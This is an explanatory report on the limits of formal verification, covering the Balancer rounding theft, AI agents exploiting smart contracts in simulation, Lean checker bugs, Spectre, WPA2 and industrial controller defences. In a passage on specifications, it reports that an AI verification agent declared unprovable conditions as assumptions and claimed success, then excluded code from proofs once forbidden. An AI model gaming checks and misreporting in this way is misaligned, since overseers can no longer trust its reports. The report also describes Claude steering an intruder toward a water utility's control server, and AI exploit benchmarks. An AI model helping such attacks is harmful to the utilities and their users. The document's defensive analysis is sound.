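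| Rounding | Shares given up | Pool holds | Pool owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 1 | 298 | 297 |
| down | 0 | 298 | 300 |

Rounding down makes the withdrawal free. After 50 such withdrawals the pool holds 200 tokens and owes 300, so the last depositors to leave get nothing.

Certora's prover automates this kind of reasoning. An engineer writes the invariant as a rule, and the tool combines it with the compiled contract in one large formula. A solver looks for values that satisfy the invariant before a call and violate it afterwards. For the faulty pool, it might return *H* = 300, *S* = 100 and *x* = 2. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the invariant is true after every call, and nobody has to write the proof by hand. But solvers often run out of time on multiplication and division with 256-bit unknowns, so engineers may replace difficult arithmetic with something simpler.

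### The Balancer theft

Balancer is an exchange on which people trade against pools of tokens. On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take more than $125 million from its version 2 and other projects' copies of it. About $45 million was reportedly recovered (BlockSec, *#3 Balancer V2 Incident*, 2026).

A Balancer user can ask for an exact amount of one token, and the pool works out how much of another to charge. If the requested token is worth more than one unit of an underlying asset, the pool first multiplies the amount by a rate. The code rounded this product down, so the pool charged for slightly less than the user took. At a rate of 1.2, 9 units should count as 10.8 but counted as 10, which is about 7% too little.

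A token is usually divisible into 10<sup>18</sup> units, so the rounding error is negligible in an ordinary trade. Verichains' *Balancer Exploit* notes, based on comments in the code, that the developers knew about the rounding but underestimated its impact. The attackers made the error significant by first trading nearly all the tokens out of a pool. They paid with the pool's own shares, which Balancer let them owe until the end of the transaction. Repeated trades of tiny amounts then lowered the value of the shares, so the attackers could settle their debt cheaply.

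The auditing firm Trail of Bits had questioned the same rounding in October 2021, when reviewing a different type of pool, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). It could not tell whether anyone could exploit the error, so it recorded the severity as undetermined and recommended thorough fuzzing. In September 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that attackers later drained, but the faulty mathematical library was outside the agreed scope.

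Certora verified parts of these pools in 2022. It proved that users' shares never add up to more than the total issued, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets. The faulty three-token pool also satisfies both properties, because a free withdrawal creates no shares and leaves everyone's share balance unchanged.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) names two missing properties that would have exposed the error. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a user with more than they started with, and no operation should lower the value of a share. In the three-token pool, the free withdrawal lowers the value of a share from 3 tokens to 2.98.

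Stating these properties might not have been enough, because Certora had replaced some of the pool's mathematical functions with simplified versions, which can hide small rounding errors. Balancer's version 3, which the theft did not affect, specifies the direction of rounding for every calculation. Its central contract is still too complex for Certora's prover, so Certora proved the swap property for a simplified pool and added tests. Trail of Bits says the common rule of always rounding in the pool's favour doesn't cover every case either, because errors can build up over a series of operations.

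Verification has also caught errors of this general kind. In June 2025 Certora reported that it had found and corrected a flaw in how infiniFi, another financial protocol, handled redemptions. Thefts get much more attention than flaws fixed in time, so the famous cases make verification look worse than it is.

### How much AI agents can steal in simulations

Anyone can copy a blockchain's state at a past moment and try attacks on the copy, so researchers can measure in dollars what an AI agent could have stolen.

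Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes the most recent test, which measured only whether agents could find flaws. Dedaub gave agents the eight codebases it had already audited, without the reports. On the six written in Solidity, Ethereum's main language, the typical agent found 45% of the 22 serious bugs in October 2026, up from 23% in June. A single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines. Across all eight codebases, the agents together found 17 of the 22 bugs that the auditors rated critical or high, but only 15 of the 39 rated medium. The bugs they missed were often in accounting or business logic, like Balancer's.

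The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the human auditors had missed. Mansouri does not think agents can replace auditors yet, because an audit is supposed to find every bug, whereas an attacker needs only one.

In June 2026 Huang and colleagues tested how well AI agents could exploit smart contracts, using 200 past attacks. They told each agent which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had, and gave it 30 minutes. GPT-5.5 captured on average 44% of the original attacker's profit, for a simulated total of $57.4 million, at a cost of $2.39 per case. On the 94 contracts for which the researchers could test repairs, only 23% of GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack and still let legitimate transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 99% of the attacks, but nearly always by breaking the contract for legitimate users.

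Many of those attacks were public before the models' training ended. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, with up to eight attempts at each, and took a simulated $35 million.

Two months earlier, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, had found almost the opposite. OpenAI and two partners had released a test called EVMbench in February and reported that the best agent exploited 72% of a selected set of flaws. Peng and colleagues tried five agents on 22 attacks that happened after the models' release. None of the 110 pairings produced a working exploit, although the best agent identified 65% of the flaws.

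Better models explain only part of the difference, because in a late-2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.5 had already exploited 13 of 20 contracts that were new to it. The set-ups also differed. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents the source code, a million units of currency, a tool for finding good trades and up to eight attempts. The agents that Peng and colleagues tested had to fetch the contract's state and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. A serious attacker would build such tools and could borrow the money, so Xiao and colleagues' set-up is probably the better guide to the danger.

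Contracts that people have already robbed are known to be vulnerable, so Xiao and colleagues also ran agents on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's average cost per contract was $1.22, while the average return was

$$\frac{\$3{,}694}{2{,}849} \approx \$1.30$$

Searching contracts almost at random was therefore barely profitable in October 2025. It should be more profitable now, because models need fewer tokens per exploit and find more flaws. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

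The totals depend heavily on a few high-value contracts. In the 2025 study, two contracts made up 92% of the $4.6 million that agents took from contracts attacked after their training. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the simulated takings of Anthropic's models have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but one large contract can change that figure greatly. The success rates are better evidence of how much the agents have improved.

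### Buterin's case for AI-assisted verification

In *A shallow dive into formal verification*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) considers AI bug-finding a serious but temporary problem, after which defenders will be better off than before. He credits this to formal verification, along with safer languages, sandboxes and better testing. He disagrees with programmers who have concluded that defenders must now spend more on AI than attackers do, or stop publishing their source code.

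Buterin argues that AI can write enormous amounts of code but makes mistakes, and that proofs can restore the lost accuracy. An AI system could write very fast machine-level code and prove that it behaves exactly like a slower version that people can read. His main example is evm-asm, an EVM written directly in RISC-V instructions. *evm.asm*, the project's own description, calls it a prototype for research and education.

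He thinks the method works best where the property to be proved is much simpler than the program. A STARK, for instance, lets one computer convince others that program *P* with input *x* produced output *y*, so that they don't have to run *P* themselves. The software is complicated, but its security property is only that if the check succeeds, either *P*(*x*) = *y* or someone has broken the underlying hash function.

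Flaws in systems of this kind are especially dangerous because theft can go unnoticed. A month after Buterin's essay, the cryptocurrency project Zcash disclosed that a similar proof system was missing a condition, which would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. According to Axiom, the flaw went undetected through four years of testing and audits until a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models.

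Buterin accepts that the specification may still be wrong. For example, ten versions of the EVM could be provably equivalent and share a fatal flaw. He proposes specifying the intended behaviour in several independent ways and proving that the program satisfies them all. For Balancer, that would have meant adding the swap and share-value properties to the ones Certora proved. Both properties are short, but someone would have had to think of them before the attackers did.

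He also expects software to divide into a small, secure core, which would include Ethereum, and less trusted programs that run in sandboxes. Most of his examples are parts of Ethereum itself, which changes slowly and has many expert developers, while the contracts that run on it often come from small teams in a hurry. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that an audit of a few weeks can rarely produce a proof about the deployed code, because the software is still changing and often lacks a precise specification. The company mostly uses formal methods to look for bugs. AI provers could reduce the time needed for a proof, but the developers would still have to decide what their contract should guarantee.

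### Manipulated prices and stolen keys

A common objection is that many thefts do not require a contract to violate its specification. Suppose an exchange pool holds 1,000 of token A and 1,000 of token B, and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays at 1,000,000. One B is then worth one A. If someone pays in 1,000 A, they receive 500 B, which leaves 2,000 A and 500 B in the pool and raises its price for B to 4 A. A lending contract that relies on this price would lend four times as much against the same B. Even if the contract is proved never to lend more than half the collateral's value at the reported price, it could still lose its money.

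The objection is only partly right about such attacks. A specification can assume that the attacker controls the reported price and still require the loan to stay covered at the true price. The lending contract would then fail verification until its designers used a price that nobody can change so quickly, such as an average over several hours. Prices from outside the blockchain are harder to handle, because no proof about the contract can establish that they are true.

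Stolen keys are a bigger problem. Thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in a single attack, which Trail of Bits classifies as a failure of operational security. That is more than the $1.1 billion attackers made in all the incidents Huang and colleagues collected. Xiao and colleagues' figures also leave out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the damage with withdrawal limits, delays and a way to pause the contract. Developers could also prove that a withdrawal limit works, for example that no more than 1% of a pool's money can leave in a day, whoever signs the transactions. The limit would protect depositors even from a thief with the owner's key, unless that key also lets its holder change the limit or replace the contract's code. If owners keep the power to repair a verified contract, anyone who steals their key can use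 that power to remove the contract's protections.

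## How attacks succeed against verified software

A proof rules out an attack only if its trusted base is correct. An attacker can look for a mistake in the specification, the machine model, the unverified code around the program, or the proof checker, or steal a password instead. Researchers have found failures of all these kinds, and they need different remedies.

### Wrong and incomplete specifications

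*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote and verified a large collection of security software. Most of the software is in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for verification, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about it. For the network protocols, those conditions showed that the code would not crash, but not that it implemented the protocols correctly.

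One of the programs was a prototype of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. The client and server agree on a secret *K* and compute *H*, a hash of their handshake. They then derive several keys, using a different letter *X* for each:

```
the standard       hash(K, H, X, session identifier)
the agent's code   hash(K, X, H, session identifier)
```

The agent had swapped two fields. The program still passed every proof because no condition specified their order. The handshake also appeared to work, since it depends on *H* but not on the derived keys. The mistake became apparent when the program connected to OpenSSH and the first encrypted packet decrypted wrongly. Testing the agent's client against a server with the same code would not have exposed it, because both sides would have derived the same wrong keys.

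This mistake stopped the program from working, so someone was bound to notice it. An omission is more dangerous when everything still works. In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake of WPA2, for years the main Wi-Fi security standard, keeps the session key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker within radio range could still decrypt traffic.

A WPA2 device encrypts packet number *n* by combining the message *m* with a stream of bits *S* computed from the session key *k* and the number *n*:

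$$c = m \oplus S(k, n)$$

The device must never use the same *k* and *n* for two messages. It installs the key and starts counting packets when it receives the third message of the handshake. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again. An attacker could block the reply to cause this, and many devices then installed the same key a second time and restarted the count. Two packets with the same number now used the same stream, which cancels out:

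$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

An attacker who could guess one message could therefore read the other. The attacker never learned *k*, so the 2005 theorem was still true. Its model did not include key installation, so it could not express the requirement that a device install the key only once. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger added key installation and repeated messages to a Tamarin model of WPA2 and proved that the repaired protocol resists these attacks.

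### Hardware behaviour outside the model

Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing. Consider this code, in which an attacker chooses `i`:

```c
if (i < length)
    x = table[512 * data[i]];
```

If `length` has to be fetched from memory, the processor predicts the result of the comparison and carries on instead of waiting. The attacker first supplies many valid values of `i`, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then supplies one that is out of bounds. The processor reads a byte beyond `data`, perhaps part of a key. If that byte is 83, it loads `table[512 * 83]` into its cache. When `length` arrives, the processor discards `x`, but the loaded part of `table` stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 possible places in `table`, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

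In an ordinary formal semantics of C or of machine instructions, the second line never runs when `i` is too large. A valid proof of memory safety, even one about the binary, can therefore fail to rule out this leak. One repair is to calculate the index without a branch, so that it becomes zero whenever `i` is out of bounds. Proving that the repair works requires a model that includes the processor's wrong guesses and its cache. Researchers have built such models, but processor makers publish little about how their chips guess, so a model may leave out other shortcuts the chips take.

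Memory chips can also fail in a way that most models exclude. They store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and reading one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in the next row. In 2015, Google researchers used this effect, called Rowhammer, to take control of a Linux machine by changing the tables that determine which memory a program may use.

A verified kernel would also be vulnerable to attacks that flip bits in memory. The seL4 proof covers only the kernel's own steps, so if a bit flips between two of them, memory may no longer match the specification. Error-correcting memory makes such attacks harder, but researchers have bypassed it.

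### Unverified code around the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results.

The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects a verified program to its surroundings. For example, a proof might treat a message as a structured value, while the shim layer converts it to bytes for the network and back. If the shim layer misreads the bytes, the verified program will correctly process a request that no client sent.

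In the mailing-list discussion *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) stressed that the researchers had spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols themselves and found none, whereas unverified distributed systems have many known errors. Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would use systems checked by other methods with the same resources. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that verification was good value in 2017, but it does not weaken the evidence that the proofs held where they applied.

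The dispute over libcrux, the verified library that supplies OpenSSH's post-quantum key exchange, shows how hard it can be for users to know which code the proofs cover. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's code for ML-DSA signatures gave different outputs on different machines, according to Symbolic Software (2026). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) then listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. In one, versions of the code for different processors used different byte orders, which caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Another was an integer overflow that could make a program reuse a number meant to be used only once, the same kind of reuse that exposed Wi-Fi traffic.

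Cryspen, which develops libcrux, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), responded by reporting two errors in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Even if Cryspen was right about the code at the time, its reply is little help to users, because they install the verified and unverified parts together.

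*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies places where hax, a tool that translates Rust into F* for verification, can change the meaning of a program. A valid proof may then be about a program slightly different from the original.

The buffer overflow beneath the Lean port of zlib was in Lean's runtime, which every proof about a Lean program takes on trust. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory. A ZIP file can state a length of 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, and in 64-bit arithmetic

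$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime therefore set aside only 23 bytes, and the program could read far more than that into them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a 156-byte file was enough to trigger this overflow. The port's ZIP parser, which had not been verified, took the length from the file without checking it against the file's actual size, the same mistake OpenSSL's programmers made in Heartbleed. A smaller but still far too large length made the program run out of memory and crash. A proof that the parser never requests more memory than the file's size justifies would have prevented both attacks.

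### Errors in the proof checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to a bug in Lean's own checker, called its kernel, and reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone could use such a proof to "prove" that the OpenSSL code with the Heartbleed bug was secure.

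*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains the cause. When Lean's checker expanded certain nested data types, it dropped some of their parameters before checking them, so a proof could hide a meaningless expression in them. The version of nanoda that Kumar used did check those parameters, but an unrelated bug made it accept the particular expression hidden in this proof. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, and Lean's developers had a fix for theirs within an hour of the report.

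Only a program that sent definitions directly to the checker could trigger the Lean bug, because the route ordinary proofs take catches the expressions that cause it. The danger is therefore greatest when the proof's author is dishonest, or is an AI agent that looks for anything the checker will accept. Openwall (2026) warns that a malicious software dependency could exploit the bug to give false results to people who rely on Lean-verified code, and quotes de Moura's prediction that "this is going to keep happening."

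A few days before the Collatz case, Patrick Hulin had found another bug in Lean's checker with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in one of Lean's string functions to produce a very short false proof. The proof works only if the user trusts Lean's compiler as well as its checker. Automatic solvers have similar bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, which many verification tools use.

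A second, independent checker can catch errors that get past a proof system's own. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, did not know of a case where this had happened, but two days later de Moura reported some. An OpenAI researcher using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's checker, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from false proofs that people had relied on.

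The checkers must be designed independently, though. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's own checker because its developer had copied that part of Lean's design. Nanoda, another checker, handled that part differently, so an attacker needed a second bug to fool both it and Lean's checker.

In October, de Moura (2026) announced two new checkers in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The theorem states that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there is a model in set theory in which all of them hold. A contradiction cannot hold in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one unless set theory is inconsistent. On eight threads, con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

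Lean's original checker verified the proof about con-leche, so a remaining bug in that checker could in principle have let a false proof through. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To guard against bugs in either, the developers used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Compiler or runtime bugs would make both accept a false proof only if the bugs in Lean and Rust produced the same wrong answer, which is very unlikely. But rechecking is not yet practical for the largest proofs, some of which have more than 50 million lines.

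### Attacks that need no software flaw

In 2021, criminals used the password to an old remote-access account to get into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days. A proof that only someone with the right password can log in would still have been true. After the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the company first pointed to a compromised staff laptop. Trail of Bits asks whether security controls can recognise when a valid signature gives an attacker control of a wallet.

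Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) lists several other breaches from a single week. The password manager Bitwarden shipped a backdoor from a compromised dependency. Attackers breached the hosting company Vercel through an outside AI tool that had too much access. At Lovable, a service for building apps with AI, any user could read any other user's project.

Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, argues that writing a specification would help even here, because designers have to list everyone and everything the system trusts. This is convincing for Lovable, where the missing rule was that users may read only projects they have permission to see, but less so for Bitwarden. A malicious update replaces the verified program with a different one, as the liblzma backdoor illustrates. Users could demand a new proof with every update, but a backdoor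 need not crash or misuse memory, so a proof of crash freedom would not reveal it. A specification cannot prevent password theft either, though designers can limit the damage, as withdrawal limits do in smart contracts.

### What people should mean by "verified"

Keles proposes naming the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified", partly because proofs are harder for outsiders to evaluate than bug reports. Anyone can run the input in a bug report and see the failure, but few readers can check everything in a theorem's trusted base. When verification took years of expert work, peer review gave people some reason to think the theorem was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine.

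Under this rule, anyone who wanted to say that Google DeepMind had verified Signal would instead have to name the program, the properties proved and the assumptions. This is clumsy, but a buyer would know what to ask about next, and it would have prevented much of the argument about libcrux.

Tolmach and Klaus, of Runtime Verification, argue that specifications and models are now the main difficulty, and they cite several tests of how well AI systems write them. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of etcd, a widely used database, consistent. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Such specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

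Another test used the false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI translator wrote this in Lean with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the false claim becomes provable. A software specification can fail in the same way if it assumes something about the input that is never true.

Running more proof checkers does not catch mistakes in the specification. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses this rule to write a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the misleading version, 3 and 3 pass as the two primes for every even number from 6 up, because 6 minus any of those numbers is 0.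 Six checkers accepted the proof. Software specifications can contain the same mistake when they treat lengths as natural numbers. For example, a specification might require that a heartbeat message's payload length *p* and total length *R* satisfy *p* ≤ *R* − 19. For a message of only 10 bytes, this becomes *p* ≤ 0, which allows an empty payload even though the message is too short to be valid.

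An agent may also weaken the task on purpose. When Philipp's agent could not prove some conditions about its ML-KEM code, it declared them as assumptions and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that earns money from writing specifications, but they cite other researchers' tests, and Philipp independently reached a similar conclusion. Tolmach and Klaus's argument applies mainly to program-specific properties. Crash freedom needs much less specification, because a buffer overflow is a bug in any program.

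### Reducing the risk

One way to reduce what people must trust is to prove properties of binaries instead of source code. Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. They must also read the specification, which can be long. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), understanding the statement of one recent AI-written mathematical proof involves about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

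Developers can also test specifications and models against real systems. Tolmach and Klaus recommend compiling the model into a program and using differential fuzzing to compare it with the original. They also prefer translators that follow fixed rules to AI translators, because correcting one faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. Philipp tested the SSH program against OpenSSH and the cryptography against published examples. Those examples exposed an error in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys. The code was correct only for the smallest key size, and examples at that size had passed. Philipp also checked for timing leaks with measurement tools and made the agent correct its code until they found none, which provides some assurance but less than a proof.

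Philipp also suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a prover can read. The swapped fields in SSH would then have caused a proof to fail. This would not have prevented the Wi-Fi attack, because the WPA2 standard itself allowed devices to reinstall the key. Another suggestion is to have separate AI agents write programs and tests from the same standard and look for disagreements. But agents that run on the same model may all misread the same sentence.

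Red teams can find what the formal model leaves out because they attack the real system. The HACMS tests did this for seL4, though their rules excluded attacks on hardware. A list of a proof's assumptions gives a red team a good place to start, and AI makes such searches easy enough to repeat. Claude found the overflow in Lean's runtime with about 19 hours of fuzzing, and it had not been told that the program it was testing was verified.

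## Industrial and embedded systems that cannot be rewritten

Pumps, circuit breakers and assembly lines usually depend on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, for example by opening a valve when a tank is nearly empty. Owners expect a PLC to last as long as the machinery around it, often 20 years or more. By then the maker may have gone out of business or lost the source code, or nobody may be able to run the old compiler.

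Even an owner who has the source code may be unable to change the program. A plant that runs day and night may stop for maintenance only once a year. Safety certificates often apply to one exact version of the software, so a repair can mean repeating part of the certification. *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*, from the American engineering company Draper, describes recertification as mostly the manual work of reading through supporting documents. Hospitals have similar trouble. The news site CyberScoop reported that Jim O'Neill, a US health official, said patching a vulnerability takes 491 days on average in health care, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries.

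### Commands without authentication

For many controllers, a proof that the code is correct would not stop the simplest attack. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common in industry, sends commands like this one, shown in hexadecimal:

```
00 01     00 00      00 06    01     06         00 10      03 E8
message   protocol   length   unit   function   register   value
number
```

Function 6 means "write", so this message tells device 1 to store the value 1,000 in register 16. If that register sets the speed, in tenths of a per cent, of a pump that adds chlorine to drinking water, the pump now runs at full speed. The message has no field for a password or signature, so the controller cannot distinguish the operator from anyone else who can reach it. A proof that the controller implements Modbus correctly would not prevent this attack, because a correct controller carries out valid commands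 whoever sends them. A newer version of the protocol runs over TLS, but old devices generally don't support it.

In July 2026, attackers used this kind of access to target more than 100 American water systems exposed to the internet, most often through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported that attackers had changed controllers' passwords to lock out operators and changed network addresses to disconnect the devices. Some utilities had to tell residents to boil their water, and some ran their plants by hand for long periods. Changing a password or an address is a normal function of a controller, so a controller with no memory errors would have made the same changes.

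### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

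The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server running vNode, a platform that connects industrial equipment to office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* points out that the attacker had not asked for industrial targets. Claude recommended the server as a priority, noticed that its login needed only a single password, read the vendor's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords. Two rounds of automated guessing failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system.

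The important weaknesses were that a computer on the office network could open the platform's login page and that only one password protected it. Dragos considers the attacker's techniques well known. Claude made them faster by building and refining its tools, including a 17,000-line program, in hours instead of days or weeks.

This intrusion is a poor example of why critical software should be proved correct, though Galois cites it as one. As far as anyone knows, the login page worked as intended, and the danger was a guessed password, much like the stolen one at Colonial Pipeline. It would have been more useful to prove that the network's configuration permitted no chain of connections from an office computer to the control platform.

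Dragos also judged that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems. That may already be changing. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

### Gateways that check every message

If nobody can change a controller's software, the owner can put a small computer called a gateway between the controller and the network. The gateway can require a cryptographic login and then pass plain Modbus to the controller over a short cable. After the July attacks, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended gateways and firewalls, along with lists of which devices may communicate, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

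The gateway itself must withstand malicious messages, and ordinary industrial software often handles them badly. *AFL-ICP* (2026) fuzzed open-source code for several industrial protocols. One library accepted Modbus messages with an invalid protocol number, and another program waited forever for the rest of an incomplete header. A third, for a protocol used in power grids, failed to check a message's length and accessed memory out of bounds, much as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed.

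A verified parser avoids such mistakes. The engineer describes the permitted messages, and a tool generates the code that checks them. For the chlorine pump, the description might be:

```
protocol = 0, length = 6, unit = 1, and either

function = 3, 1 ≤ value ≤ 125                (read up to 125 registers)
function = 6, register = 16, value ≤ 300     (run the pump at up to 30%)
```

EverParse, one such tool, turns a description like this into C code that provably accepts only messages that match the description and never reads outside the message. The gateway would therefore block the command to run the pump at full speed. Because it drops any message that matches no rule, an engineer who forgets a rule blocks a legitimate command instead of admitting a dangerous one. *RecordFlux* (2019) presents a similar generator and applies it to the TLS heartbeat message.

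The same method can control who may send a command, because a user's role or a permission bit can be checked like any other field of a message. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) uses EverParse this way on seL4, in a reference deployment that covers a real firewall. This is the closest thing so far to a complete verified gateway, but it is much weaker evidence than years of use in a plant would be. ARIA's call for proposals lists retrofittable components for network boundaries as a promising target.

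Writing the format description takes most of the effort. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) used AI agents to produce EverParse descriptions of 20 Internet formats from standards documents and example messages. For an undocumented protocol, recordings of a plant's own traffic could serve as the examples. But a month of recordings may not include an emergency shutdown, and a gateway that blocks a shutdown could be worse than no gateway.

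Before adopting a parser stricter than their current one, owners need to know that it won't reject or misread valid traffic. *Leapfrog* (2022) describes a way to prove that two parsers agree on everything except malformed packets. In its example, a customer discovered that a router could fill in a wrong value from a malformed packet.

A gateway will pass a harmful command if its rules permit it. An attacker who takes over the operator's computer could switch the pump between 0 and 30% every second, and a parser that examines one message at a time would accept every message. Preventing this requires rules about the order and timing of commands. The gateway also protects only the connections that go through it. CISA warns that operators, vendors and contractors have installed cellular modems that may be undocumented and that routine scans may miss.

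### One-way links

If people outside the plant only need to see readings, a one-way link can block commands. The plant's end of an optical fibre has a transmitter and the office end has only a receiver, so the office cannot send anything back. This guarantee comes from the hardware and needs no proof about software. American nuclear power plants have long used such links.

Modbus cannot run across one, because a Modbus client has to ask for each reading. A computer inside the plant therefore does the asking and sends copies of the answers out. The office also cannot request a lost packet again, so the sender repeats each one. If the link loses one packet in 1,000 and the sender transmits each reading three times, the chance of losing all three copies is

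$$0.001^3 = 10^{-9}$$

provided the losses are independent. At ten readings a second, the office would miss about one reading every three years.

With a one-way link in Monterrey, a server on the office side could have displayed the plant's readings, but an attacker with the right password still could not have sent a command. The main drawback is that nobody can operate or repair the plant remotely. Small utilities with pumping stations spread over a wide area may not have enough staff to do this work on site, which is probably why some of them installed modems. A one-way link also does not stop malicious software that arrives on a contractor's laptop.

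### Running old software inside a virtual machine

Much industrial software runs on ordinary PCs, including the programs behind the screens that operators use to run a plant. If such a program needs an obsolete version of Windows, the owner could put the whole system in a virtual machine on seL4. In DARPA's helicopter and quadcopter tests, seL4 confined a compromised Linux system. A separate component, such as a verified parser, would check every message the old system sends to the controllers.

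The proofs do not yet fit this use well. Old PCs have x86 processors, and no verified x86 configuration of seL4 supports virtual machines. The worst of the seL4 flaws fixed in July 2026 was in such an unverified configuration. The Arm versions have better proofs, but an Arm processor would have to emulate an x86 processor to run the old software, which is slow.

Most of the work is finding every device, licence key and network connection that the old program relies on. Controllers themselves are rarely suitable, because their programs depend on special hardware and exact timing. An attacker who gets into the old system can still show the operator false readings.

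### Patching a binary without its source code

Some flaws have to be repaired in the device itself. An owner without the source code cannot recompile the program for CHERI or with Fil-C, but can change a few instructions in the binary. Engineers used to do this by hand, which DARPA (2019) described as slow, with little assurance that the system would keep running properly. DARPA's Assured Micropatching (AMP) programme aimed to automate the work and to prove that a patch changes nothing else.

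One way to repair a faulty function in a binary is to decompile it into C, fix the C, recompile it and put it back. Decompilers make mistakes that break this process. For example, a decompiler may mistake one data structure for several separate variables. The compiler may then store them in a different order, so that untouched functions that use the structure read the wrong bytes. *SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) takes the original layout from the binary and preserves it.

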